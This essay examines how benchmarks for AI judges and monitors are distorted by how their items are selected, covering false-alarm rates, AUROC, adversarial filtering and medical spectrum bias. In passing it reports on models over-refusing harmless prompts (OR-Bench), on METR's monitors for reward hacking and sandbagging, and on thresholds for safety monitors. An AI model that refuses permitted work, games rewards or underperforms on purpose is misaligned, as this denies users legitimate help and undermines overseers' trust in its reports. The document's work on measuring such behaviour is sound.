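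To see what all four systems had missed, Gun had two stronger language models read a sample of filings in full. The sample included 220 filings in which all four systems had found nothing, and the stronger models found a threshold in 16 of those. After weighting the sample to represent all filings, Gun estimated that about 31% state a threshold and that 3.7% state one that all four systems missed. That is roughly one in eight of the filings that state a threshold, so none of the four could have a recall above about 88%. A system with a true recall of 70% would score about 80% on a benchmark built by pooling all four systems' correct flags.

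Gun traced all 16 misses to rules that the systems had in common:

- Five thresholds lay outside the passages that the systems received.
- Eight were of a kind that the prompt did not ask for, though Gun's definition included them.
- Two gave the threshold as a formula, and a checking rule accepted only plain numbers.
- All four systems extracted the last one correctly, but the sentence ran across a page break. Their quotations left out the page number in the middle, so an automatic check could not find them in the text and threw them out.

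None of the 16 cases involved a passage that four models had been given, told to find, and overlooked. The share of unanimous negatives with a missed threshold also depends on the definition, falling from about 5% to about 1% when only the plainest kind of covenant counts. The readers were language models too, so they may have missed some thresholds themselves. Even so, the cases imply that if the company ran A and B with the same rubric on transcripts shortened in the same way, their misses would overlap however different the two models were.

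The material a judge is given can matter more than the choice of judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not include the cost, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. In all three runs, a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it. The same judge flagged the reply when it could also read the passages.

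Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, on a larger set of labelled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. If a curating judge never saw the sources, its benchmark would contain few failures that can be found only by checking them, and an evaluator that did read the sources would get little credit for its main advantage.

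A judge may even flag failures that it has no means of detecting. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a judge that received only the outcome of an agent's work, not the individual steps. In 200 runs the researchers had inserted faults that left the final reply unchanged, so the judge received exactly the same prompt as for the fault-free version of the run. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. The rate was highest for faults that occurred only in conversations where a customer was due a refund, which suggests that the judge was reacting to the situation. (A judge that read every step flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 clean ones.)

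Suppose an AI judge tends to flag conversations about refunds, and the runs it flags do contain faults. Human reviewers would confirm the flags, and the benchmark would fill up with refund conversations. Another judge with the same tendency would then score well on it without detecting any faults.

### Failing to notice and failing to record

An AI judge can miss failures because its scoring form has no category for them. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge could mark down a coffee-ordering agent's conversations for misunderstanding the customer's intent, using the wrong brand voice, or personalizing poorly. Human reviewers found 30 recurring problems, and half of them were in areas the form didn't cover, such as keeping track of the cart, asking for confirmation before placing an order, or handling allergies.

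The researchers also sorted the problems by how much of the conversation a reader needs to see to spot them. They rated the judge's chances of catching defects visible in a single turn, such as a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language, as "medium". For defects that span several turns, the ratings ran from "low" to practically none. In one case, the customer asks for a total, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then says to confirm the order, but the agent has lost track of which order that is. These multi-turn defects are much like the subtle failures in the invented example.

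But these ratings are the researchers' own summary, not measured rates, and they are based on small samples. The system's pass-or-fail check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch, so its true detection rate could be from about 6% to 55%. In another batch, it caught none of 23 defects. These results all come from one judge and one ordering agent.

The zero also had little to do with what the judge noticed, because the pass-or-fail check depended only on technical failures and a few fixed rules, not on the judge's scores. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and none of those 125 failed the check. By a keyword search, 114 of the notes concerned the cart or the order confirmation. In 113 of those 114 cases, the judge had marked the conversation down for brand voice because the form had no better option. The keyword search shows what the judge wrote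 about, not whether it was right, so the notes can't be used to calculate the judge's sensitivity. They do suggest that much of the loss happened after the judge had noticed something.

The content of a flagged-only benchmark therefore depends on which output counts as a flag. If curators had used the pass-or-fail check, they would have collected no failures from those 220 conversations. If they had sent every conversation with a bug note to reviewers, they would have collected many of the cart and confirmation failures that the check missed. Two judges using the same poorly designed form would appear to miss the same failures, even if one had described those failures in its notes.

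### No benchmark yet built from two judges' flags

The most direct test would be to run two curating judges over the same outputs, build one benchmark from each judge's confirmed flags, and score the same evaluators on both. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so the size of the bias can only be inferred from how much judges' errors overlap.

The closest evidence is a check in *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of artificial conversations in which the judge has to find a deliberate flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote the original set and ranked second of 21 judges on it. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 dropped to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

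So the model used to build a benchmark can gain several places on it, much as judge A does on its own flags. The stable order of the other 19 is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether a flagged-only benchmark would rank them correctly, because both versions contain flaws that a model was told to write, and neither leaves out the flaws that a particular judge missed.

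## How the items counted as sound distort false-alarm rates

An evaluator's measured false-alarm rate depends on where the benchmark's sound items come from. Curators can use outputs that the curating judge flagged but human reviewers cleared, outputs that the judge never flagged, or outputs that a person has read and found sound. This choice can change the measured rate more than tenfold.

Suppose that 300 of the company's 9,000 sound transcripts look suspicious, for instance because the agent grants a refund that seems forbidden but falls under an exception. Judge A wrongly flags 180 of these and 75 of the 8,700 plain ones, which accounts for its 255 false alarms. B and C each flag 50% of the suspicious transcripts and 1% of the plain ones. Each therefore wrongly flags 237 of the 9,000, a true false-alarm rate of 2.6%.

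| Items used as sound | Number | B's measured rate | C's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sound transcripts (true rate) | 9,000 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| A's rejected flags | 255 | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Unflagged transcripts, presumed sound | 9,100 | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Unflagged transcripts, confirmed sound by a reader | A random sample | 1.7% | 1.7% |

### Rejected flags are unusually hard sound items

A's rejected flags are sound transcripts that A wrongly flagged. Using them as the sound items requires no extra review, because the reviewers have already read them. Suspicious transcripts make up 3% of all sound transcripts but 71% of A's rejected flags, so B's false-alarm rate on the rejected flags is more than 13 times its true rate. The covariance formula for sensitivity also applies here, with sound items in place of failures.

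Resembling A helps an evaluator on the failures but hurts it on the rejected flags. If C had the same overall false-alarm rate as B but flagged suspicious and plain transcripts equally often, its false-alarm rate on this set would be 2.6%, compared with B's 35.6%. The rate for A's original verdicts would be 100%, since A flagged every item in the set.

False alarms cluster like this in practice. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a judge decided whether AI-generated medical text gave a patient a particular diagnosis. A human annotator rejected 19 of the judge's 51 positive verdicts, 15 of which relied on symptoms alone. The annotator rejected only 4 of the 33 verdicts that had other evidence.

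*OR-Bench* (2024) provides the clearest measurement of the effect. It contains about 80,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, so refusing one is a kind of false alarm. Its "hard" subset is a random sample of the prompts that at least three of a group of large models refused. Claude 3 Opus, one of that group, refused 9.0% of the full set and 91.0% of the hard subset. Mistral Large, which is not listed in the group, refused 1.4% and 9.7%, respectively.

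The models' ranking also changed. An early release of GPT-3.5 Turbo, also not listed in the group, refused 34.7% of the full set, almost four times as much as Claude 3 Opus, but it refused less of the hard subset than Opus did, at 57.4%. *OR-Bench* describes the results on the subset as amplified and recommends the full set as a guide to normal use. The researchers detected refusals by keyword on the full set and with GPT-4 on the subset, but the two methods differed by less than six points on the models they checked.

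These models are old, and refusing a prompt is a different task from judging a transcript. A newer test found a similar pattern, though it compared two separate benchmarks. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), an unmodified model fully refused 26.2% of the hard subset but only 2.9% of harmless prompts sampled evenly across the categories of another collection.

Rejected flags are still useful for testing whether an evaluator can handle cases that look like failures, but the result shouldn't be read as the false-alarm rate people would see in use.

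### Missed failures that count as sound

The company could instead assume that every transcript A passed is sound. A flagged 900 of the 10,000 transcripts and passed the other 9,100, but 355 of those are failures it missed. Whenever an evaluator catches one of them, the benchmark records a false alarm.

B and C each flag about 146 of the 8,745 sound transcripts that A left unflagged. B also flags about 119 of the failures A missed, and C flags about 216. B's measured false-alarm rate is therefore 2.9% and C's is 4.0%, and the whole difference comes from failures that C was right to flag. C had already scored lower than B on sensitivity because the benchmark leaves out the failures A missed, and it now appears to raise more false alarms because it catches more of them.

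B's 2.9% is close to its true false-alarm rate only by luck, because the missed failures raise it and the absence of the 180 suspicious transcripts that A flagged lowers it.

If *m* is the share of missed failures among the items presumed sound, *s* the evaluator's sensitivity on those failures, and *f* its false-alarm rate on the rest, then

measured rate = (1 − *m*)*f* + *ms*

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, rearrange this to get the false-alarm rate, *f* = (measured rate − *ms*)/(1 − *m*). Their method takes *s* from the known failures, which works if those are a random sample of all failures, but A's flags aren't. Even if the company knew that *m* was 3.9%, using B's benchmark sensitivity of 76.2% would give an impossible false-alarm rate of about −0.07%. With B's real sensitivity on the missed failures, 33.4%,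 the formula gives the correct 1.7%.

*Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) makes the same assumption for a related method and states that biased selection violates it.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, had a person check some apparent false alarms to see how many were correct detections. They had altered source passages to make one claim in each false. Three models answered questions from the altered passages, then judged every answer against the original passages. The judges were supposed to flag any factual error, but the reference label recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted claim, so correctly flagging a different error could count as a false alarm.

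By that label, 209 (19%) of the 1,087 verdicts on answers without the planted claim were false alarms. The reviewer checked 25 of them and confirmed none as a false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had caught a different error, in two the answer had repeated the planted claim after all, and one was unclear. One answer, for example, avoided the planted claim about the US securities regulator but credited the regulator with a lease-accounting rule that the source attributes to another body.

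The reviewer found no genuine false alarms in 25 cases, but the true share among such cases could still be as high as about 12%. One person reviewed the cases, which were chosen to cover different kinds of answer, and Selvam and Ghosh caution that the review cannot be used to estimate how common false alarms are. The reviewer also read the sources strictly, and a looser reading would classify some of the flags differently. The reviewer checked 31 unflagged answers without the planted claim, and all were sound.

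The share varies widely between tasks:

- For *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), researchers examined 100 limitations that an AI system had found in scientific papers and that matched nothing in the reference list. They judged that 67 were not strictly errors. Of these, 40 were real limitations described in more detail than the list used, and 27 were plausibly valid.
- For *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026), the task was labelling biomedical concepts in text. Only 17.3% of 104 apparent false positives were correct labels that the reference annotation lacked.

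A default label can cause the same error even when a person has found the failure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-checking system whose software marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular string was missing from the metadata, even if the annotator's comment described a violation. An agent that correctly pointed out missing tax clauses was penalized for a false positive.

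Running more judges before presuming an item sound catches more flawed items, but not all of them. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain and colleagues found that all 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback.

### What it costs to confirm that an item is sound

The remaining option is to have people read unflagged transcripts. At 20 minutes each, reading 500 at random would take the company about 167 hours, more than half the time it spent on all of A's flags. The readers would find about 20 missed failures and 480 sound transcripts. An evaluator with a false-alarm rate of 1.7% would raise about eight false alarms on those 480, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 3.3%.

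Even with perfect review, the measured false-alarm rate will be too low if the company uses only these transcripts, because they exclude the ones that A wrongly flagged. Medical studies that compare very sick patients with very healthy volunteers have the same problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls such controls the "healthiest of the healthy" and explains that they make a test's specificity look too high. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* tell authors to describe how they selected participants, because selection can affect which other conditions participants have and therefore the measured accuracy.

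The company can fix this by combining both groups in their real proportions. B's rate is 35.6% on the 255 rejected flags and 1.7% on the other 8,745 sound transcripts, and the weighted average is the true 2.6%. The company would have to estimate the 8,745 from its random sample, but that estimate is right on average.

*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* supports drawing controls from the same group as the cases. In 100 simulated draws from a study of patients with suspected blood clots, samples of controls gave, on average, accuracy figures similar to those from the full group, though smaller samples were less precise. The saving came from running the new test on fewer patients, whereas the company's main expense is human labeling.

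METR faced the same choice with MALT, where people had checked only about 11% of the runs labelled benign, and it scored its judges on those reviewed runs alone. It expected 6% of the rest to be mislabelled. If a judge with a true false-alarm rate of 5% caught the mislabelled runs as often as METR's best judge caught known reward hacking, 87% of the time, its measured rate on the unreviewed runs would be 9.9%. The real distortion would probably be smaller, since failures that escaped the first search are likely to be harder to detect.

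Reviewed items can still be unrepresentative, because ordinary traffic differs from one source to another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from one collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from another collection filtered in the same way. Measuring a false-alarm rate therefore requires sound items from the setting where people will use the judge.

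### Precision, F1 and AUROC

Papers often summarize a judge's performance in a single number, which can hide these distortions. Precision and F1 both depend on the ratio of sound items to failures in the test set. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a judge scores a random failure higher than a random sound item, counting ties as half. For a judge that only answers yes or no, it equals (1 + sensitivity − false-alarm rate)/2.

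The first row below covers the whole population. Each of the other rows combines A's 645 confirmed failures with one kind of sound item. Each cell gives B's figure, then C's.

| Test set | Share of failures | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full population | 10% | 72.0%, 73.3% | 0.66, 0.69 | 0.79, 0.81 |
| With 255 rejected flags | 72% | 84.4%, 82.7% | 0.80, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.66 |
| With 9,100 presumed sound | 7% | 65.0%, 54.6% | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.87, 0.82 |
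| With 480 confirmed by readers | 57% | 98.4%, 98.2% | 0.86, 0.80 | 0.87, 0.83 |

C is better on every measure in the full population but worse on every measure in all three benchmarks. The rejected flags raise B's precision even though they multiply its false-alarm rate, because the set contains so few sound items. With the transcripts confirmed by readers, B's precision is over 98%. That would be a poor guide to its performance in use, because only 19% of its flags would be right if failures made up 1% of the company's transcripts.

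Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of failures than real traffic does, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) concludes that F1 on a benchmark is a poor guide to how a monitor performs in deployment. Similarly, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) point out in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that studies recruiting sick and healthy people separately cannot directly estimate predictive values (precision and its counterpart for negative results).

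The company could reweight the last test set so that failures made up 10% of it. B's precision would then be 84% and C's 82%, which is still too high and in the wrong order. Reweighting corrects the ratio of failures to sound items, but the failures would still include too many obvious ones and the sound items too few suspicious transcripts.

AUROC has the same weakness, because selection changes which failures and which sound items the judge has to tell apart. B's AUROC moves from 0.79 to 0.70 or 0.87 depending on the sound items. Doubling the number of sound items would leave it unchanged on average if the new ones resembled the old, because AUROC is based on rates and so doesn't favour either class when one is much larger (*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, 2026). METR's best judges reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.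 Its main results compare each behaviour only with benign runs, and METR says the version that adds runs with other bad behaviour is harder.

Wrong labels can also reverse an AUROC ranking. In a constructed example, Claesen and colleagues compared two models on 5,000 known positives and 45,000 unlabelled items. When they treated all the unlabelled items as negative, the second model led by 73.2% to 72.5%. When they assumed that 10% of them were hidden positives, the first led by 75.5% to 74.7%.

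The company can't determine from AUROC, even a correct one, how much work false alarms will create. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) raises this limitation for cancer screening. Even at B's actual false-alarm rate of only 2.6%, 9,000 sound transcripts produce 237 false alarms, which take 79 hours to read.

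## Benchmarks built from a judge's own mistakes

Some curators keep the items that a chosen model gets wrong, a method called adversarial filtering. They usually do this because the best models score close to 100% on older benchmarks, which makes those models hard to tell apart. The filtered test is harder for most models, and hardest for the model used to filter it.

Suppose the company pays people to read all 10,000 transcripts, finds all 1,000 failures, and builds a benchmark from the 355 that judge A missed.

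| Judge | True sensitivity | On the 645 failures A flagged | On the 355 failures A missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original verdicts | 64.5% | 100% | 0% |
| A, run again | 64.5% | 82% | 33% |
| B | 61% | 76% | 33% |
| C | 65% | 67% | 61% |
| D | 64% | 56% | 79% |

A's original verdicts score zero because the benchmark contains only A's mistakes. B tends to miss the same failures as A, so it scores 28 points below its true sensitivity. C loses only 4 points, and D gains 15 because it is best at catching the subtle failures that A overlooks. The benchmark correctly ranks C above B but inflates C's lead from 4 points to more than 27.

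With *a* and *b* as before, the chances that the curating judge and the evaluator flag a given failure, the formula is

benchmark sensitivity = E[*b*] − Cov(*a*, *b*) / (1 − E[*a*])

The distortion here is the covariance that inflates scores on a flagged-only benchmark, negated and divided by the share of failures that A missed. It is larger than on that benchmark because A missed fewer failures than it flagged. B's score rises 15 points on the failures A flagged and falls 28 points on those A missed.

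The covariance is normally largest for the filtering model itself, smaller for models that share its training or base, and smallest for unrelated models. The penalties should follow the same order. However, models from different companies often share errors too, so an unrelated model's score can still drop considerably.

The direction of the bias depends on whether the filter keeps a model's successes or its mistakes, which can be easy to misread. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused. Refusing is the right response, so this filter selects on success and could inflate those families' safety scores. Two of the families scored higher than the models not used in the filter. *JMedEthicBench* points out that both are known for strong safety anyway. That explanation is plausible, but the scores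 alone can't show how much the filter contributed.

### The size of the penalty

Filters often use a panel of models instead of a single model, and keep an item if few enough members answer it correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a member's own vote can never raise its score on the resulting benchmark, for any panel, threshold or set of items.

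The proof compares two panels that differ in one seat, which goes either to model *m* or to an outsider. The seat matters only for items where the other members' votes don't settle the result and the two candidates disagree. Giving the seat to *m* adds items that *m* failed and removes items that *m* passed, and neither change can raise *m*'s score. For example, suppose *m* passes 50 of the 100 items that the outsider's panel keeps. If *m* takes the seat, and four items it failed replace four that it passed, its score drops from 50% to 46%.

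This holds only if the answers used in the vote are also the ones scored. Fresh answers from the same model can be right or wrong, so their penalty has to be measured.

Li did so with stored results from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that comes in two prompt formats, and from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Li drew the panels at random from the available models.

| What Li measured | Points lost |
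|---|---|
| Own vote, panel of 8, BigCodeBench | 4.07 |
| Own vote, panel of 96, BigCodeBench | 0.39 |
| Own vote, panel of 8, MMLU | 6.48 |
| Own vote, panel of 64, MMLU | 1.03 |
| Own vote in one format, score in the other, panel of 8, BigCodeBench | 1.24 |
| No vote, but relatives hold four of the eight seats instead of one, BigCodeBench | 0.66 |

The last two rows are the best comparison of a model with its relatives, because both use votes from one prompt format and scores from the other. Giving a model one seat lowered its score about twice as much as giving its relatives three extra seats. The effect of relatives' seats is small, but Li detected it in six of the seven model lines tested.

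The effect in a published benchmark can be larger. MMLU-Pro leaves out the MMLU questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly, and four of the eight came from the Llama-2 line. Li compared how models ranked on the questions MMLU-Pro kept with how they ranked on all the questions. When the comparison included descendants of the panel models, 36 pairs of models clearly swapped places, and in every pair the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2. Yi-6B, a panel member outside that line, did slightly better on the kept questions than comparable models. MMLU-Pro's makers also reviewed the questions after the filtering, and Li could not separate the effect of that review from the effect of the panel.

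An item that one model gets wrong may be easy for another. For *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), researchers filtered legal multiple-choice questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right answer only 20.4% of the time with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which took no part in the filtering, picked it 51.5% of the time on the same items. Some of that gap must come from GPT-5.6 being the stronger model. The filter also seemed to reduce accuracy more for models that agreed more with Haiku's blind guesses, but this pattern rests on twelve data points and depends heavily on one of them.

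### LLMBar and the problem of weak judges

LLMBar, an early benchmark for AI judges, used this kind of filter (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*). The judge sees an instruction and two responses and has to pick the one that follows the instruction. The benchmark has 100 "natural" pairs, adapted from existing datasets, and 319 "adversarial" pairs, in which the wrong response is often longer or more polished. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right response is just "96", and the wrong one explains the general formula.

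To make the adversarial set harder, Zeng and colleagues had four ChatGPT-based judges compare the two responses in each candidate pair, once in each order. They dropped a pair if most of its eight verdicts were right, then checked and corrected the remaining pairs by hand.

Judges based on ChatGPT then scored between 31% and 39% on the adversarial set, depending on the prompt, below the 50% expected from guessing. They scored between 74% and 83% on the natural set. The best judge based on GPT-4 averaged 82.8% on the adversarial set.

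Some of the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4 surely reflects a difference in skill, but the filter kept the pairs that ChatGPT got wrong, so ChatGPT would have scored badly even if it had been fairly good at the task. Zeng and colleagues warn that the set is harder for judges based on ChatGPT.

The results for LLaMA-2, which had no part in the filter, don't resolve this. It scored between 33% and 43%, almost as badly as ChatGPT. Perhaps both models were weak judges misled by polished answers, in which case the filter did little to lower ChatGPT's score further. Or perhaps LLaMA-2 tended to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, so the filter lowered both scores. Scoring all the judges on the candidate pairs before filtering, with the same corrected labels, would separate the two explanations, because those scores would reflect a judge's weakness but not the effect of the filter.

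GPT-4's score may also be slightly too high. It wrote the wrong responses in 47 of the adversarial pairs, and Zeng and colleagues note that this could give it an unfair advantage on those pairs.

### AFLite and eighteen filtering models

A fairer test of the filter is to change the filtering model and keep everything else the same. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, did this with 18 language models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and an existing algorithm called AFLite. The algorithm works as follows:

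1. Train the filtering model briefly on the task, then use it to turn every item into a list of numbers that represents the item's content.
2. Draw many random subsets of the training items. On each subset, train a simple classifier to predict the right answer from those numbers.
3. For each item, calculate the share of classifiers that predict its answer correctly, leaving out any that trained on it.
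4. Remove the items whose share reaches a set threshold, because the filtering model's representation makes them easy.
5. Repeat with the items that are left, and stop when a round removes too few of them or the set has shrunk to its target size.

Phang and colleagues adapted the algorithm so that it never trained its classifiers on the test items, and applied it to four datasets. MNLI and SNLI consist of sentence pairs like those Kohli used, with three possible answers. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of the test items. Phang and colleagues then fully trained all 18 models and scored each on every filtered set.

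Stronger filtering models generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on all of MNLI, but none scored above 45% on the items left by the strongest filter, where guessing would score about 33%. Scores on the two common-sense datasets fell less.

The order of the models also depended on which one had done the filtering, even after excluding cases where a model was tested on items it had filtered. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters left all the models' scores within a range of about ten points, so a few items could change a model's rank. Much of the instability there may be noise from models scoring close to chance, which Phang and colleagues offer as one explanation. On the common-sense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though their exact order kept changing.

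The penalty for the filtering model is harder to attribute to other causes. When the filter and the tested model started from the same pretrained base, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The weakest models had no room to fall. The two copies had been trained separately from that base, so a judge that shares a base with the curating judge could well be penalized in the same way.

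People can also filter by hand, writing new items until they find ones that a model gets wrong. The ANLI dataset was made this way. On its later rounds, most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had been trying to fool, scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues had only two such datasets, so they draw no firm conclusion about this method.

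### Why selecting on mistakes collects faulty items

A model can appear to be wrong because the reference label is wrong. Filters that keep apparent mistakes therefore collect mislabeled items along with hard ones.

Suppose the people reading all 10,000 of the company's transcripts record 50 ordinary, sound transcripts as failures by clerical error. Judge A correctly passes nearly all of these, so they are counted among the failures that A seems to have missed. That set now has 405 items, 12% of them mislabelled, so a perfect judge would score only 88% on it. Among the failures A flagged, fewer than one in a thousand would be mislabelled.

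In general, if *q* is the share of candidates with a wrong label, *w* the chance that the filtering model disagrees with a wrong label, and *e* the chance that it errs on a correctly labelled item, then

share of faulty items after filtering = *qw* / (*qw* + (1 − *q*)*e*)

As the filtering model improves, *e* shrinks and the share of faulty items grows. If the company's judge had missed only 50 real failures instead of 355, half the benchmark would be mislabelled. Using a stronger model to build a harder test therefore makes careful human review more important.

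The datasets that Phang and colleagues filtered are consistent with this. Five people had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and the stronger the filtering model, the less those people had agreed about the items that remained. They had agreed strongly about the items that the first round removed. Disagreement does not prove that a label is wrong, because some items are ambiguous and others are just difficult, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which were which. But after filtering, comparisons between models depend heavily on the most disputed labels. They suggest that filtering with several models at once might spread the penalty more fairly, but it would not solve this problem.

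*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct measurement. It ran 12 models on 23,250 questions about images from 18 benchmarks. All 12 models were marked wrong on the same 695 questions, and human reviewers found that 27.8% of these, or about 193, were defective. Some had a wrong answer in the key, some were ambiguous, and for others the scoring software could not recognise a correct answer in a different form, such as a rounded number.

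Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by looking for defects before publishing. After removing questions that models could answer without the image or that nearly every model got right, they had 8,831 left. Simple rules picked out 5,477 suspicious ones, such as those where most models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Five AI judges then reviewed these, and people checked every question that at least three judges considered defective. The team removed 1,569, about 18% of the 8,831. The true number of defects could be higher, because people did not review the questions that the judges had cleared, just as a flagged-only benchmark leaves out whatever its judge did not flag.

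*RankJudge* uses a less laborious remedy. The researchers had 21 judges look for the planted flaw in each pair of conversations, then estimated each pair's difficulty from the results. They discarded the pairs that every judge got right or every judge got wrong, which left 703. They then labelled a random sample of 120 by hand and found that 17 were mislabelled or ambiguous, mostly among the hardest. The published benchmark leaves out those 17 and the hardest 5% of the rest.

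The researchers had another reason to distrust the hardest pairs. They trained copies of a small model on equal-sized samples of different difficulty, and the copy trained on the easiest group scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest fifth. This is weaker evidence than the hand-labelling, because hard examples may be worse for training a small model even when their labels are right.

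Removing the hardest items discards good difficult items together with the bad ones, and in the company's case it would mostly remove subtle failures. It also leaves many faults in place. At the rate found in the sample, about 83 of the 583 unchecked pairs would be faulty, and the cut removed only 34 pairs, so roughly 50 or more faulty pairs probably remain among the 652 published. The effect on the ranking seems small, though, since putting the hardest 5% back barely changed the order of the judges (rank correlation of at least 0.997). A benchmark made up entirely of such hard items would be much more exposed to faulty pairs.

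### Tests chosen from a laboratory's own failures

OpenAI has disclosed this kind of selection several times, with different advice about comparing the scores. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages. Experts wrote the questions, and OpenAI kept only those that most of its strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some of the questions, GPT-5) failed to answer acceptably. OpenAI warns that this confounds GPT-5's relative performance and could disadvantage all its models against other companies' models.

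OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduces FrontierScience, a set of science problems. OpenAI discarded some problems that its internal models had solved, so it expects the test to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad-style problems, with 77% against 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. A one-point lead on 100 problems means little. But if GPT-5.2 tends to make the same mistakes as the models used for filtering, the selection put it at a disadvantage, and its true lead is probably a little wider.

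OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports how often the model produced disallowed content on a set of difficult conversations. OpenAI built the set around cases in which its existing models had not yet given ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI repeats the warning in its card for GPT-5.6.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor on such a set is also risky. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about another OpenAI test, which uses real conversations where users had flagged false statements. Any new model should have a small edge there, because the test consists of cases where an earlier model failed.

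The company would see the same effect if it replaced judge A with a new version that was no better. On the 355 failures that A missed, A's stored verdicts score 0%, and the new version would score 33% if it had the same chance of catching each kind of failure. If the two versions were more consistent and disagreed on only 9% of all failures, the new one would still score about 13%. Rerunning the old version removes some of this false improvement, but not all if the old version tends to repeat its mistakes and the new one makes different ones.

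This is a problem for tracking progress within a family of models, which OpenAI recommends as a use of IndQA. OpenAI filtered the questions using the older models in its comparison, but used GPT-5 for only some of them. Part of GPT-5's measured improvement could therefore come from the filter.

Li recommends that benchmark makers name the models on the panel and their relatives, state the voting rule, and keep each model's result on every item. People comparing models could then report the panel members separately. A larger panel also helps, but mainly by reducing the penalty for a model's own vote. In Li's data, the penalty from having relatives on the panel did not shrink along with it.

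## Whether the scores hold for other failures, settings and models

Judge B's benchmark score of 76.2% could describe the 645 failures in the benchmark, all 1,000 failures in the company's transcripts, or failures the company hasn't seen yet, such as those of next year's agent. The usual definition of sensitivity doesn't specify which group. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that, for medical tests, the definition leaves open which population the patients belong to.

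Each wider claim needs a further assumption:

| Failures that the score describes | Further assumption | Does it hold for B? |
|---|---|---|
| The 645 in the benchmark | The labels are right, and B would give much the same verdicts again | Yes, in the invented example |
| All 1,000 in the same transcripts | B catches the failures A missed as often as those A flagged | No, B catches only 33.4% of the missed ones, so its true sensitivity is 61% |
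| Those in another setting or from a later model | The new failures are as easy for B to detect as the old ones | The benchmark can't show this |

Even if people read every transcript and measured B's 61% correctly, the company would still need the last assumption to apply that figure to a new agent.

### Spectrum bias in medicine

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a medical study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of patients. Researchers now call this spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how it arises. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and doctors diagnose them when some quantity, such as blood glucose, passes a cut-off. Measurement error is more likely to put a patient on the wrong side of the cut-off when the true value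 is close to it. A test is therefore more likely to miss a mild case than a severe one, so its sensitivity depends on the mix of mild and severe cases in the study.

Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an invented test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study that compares patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in a study of the general population. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and a 50% chance by the second's. Both calculations use the correct 10%, so the problem remains even after adjusting for how common the disease is.

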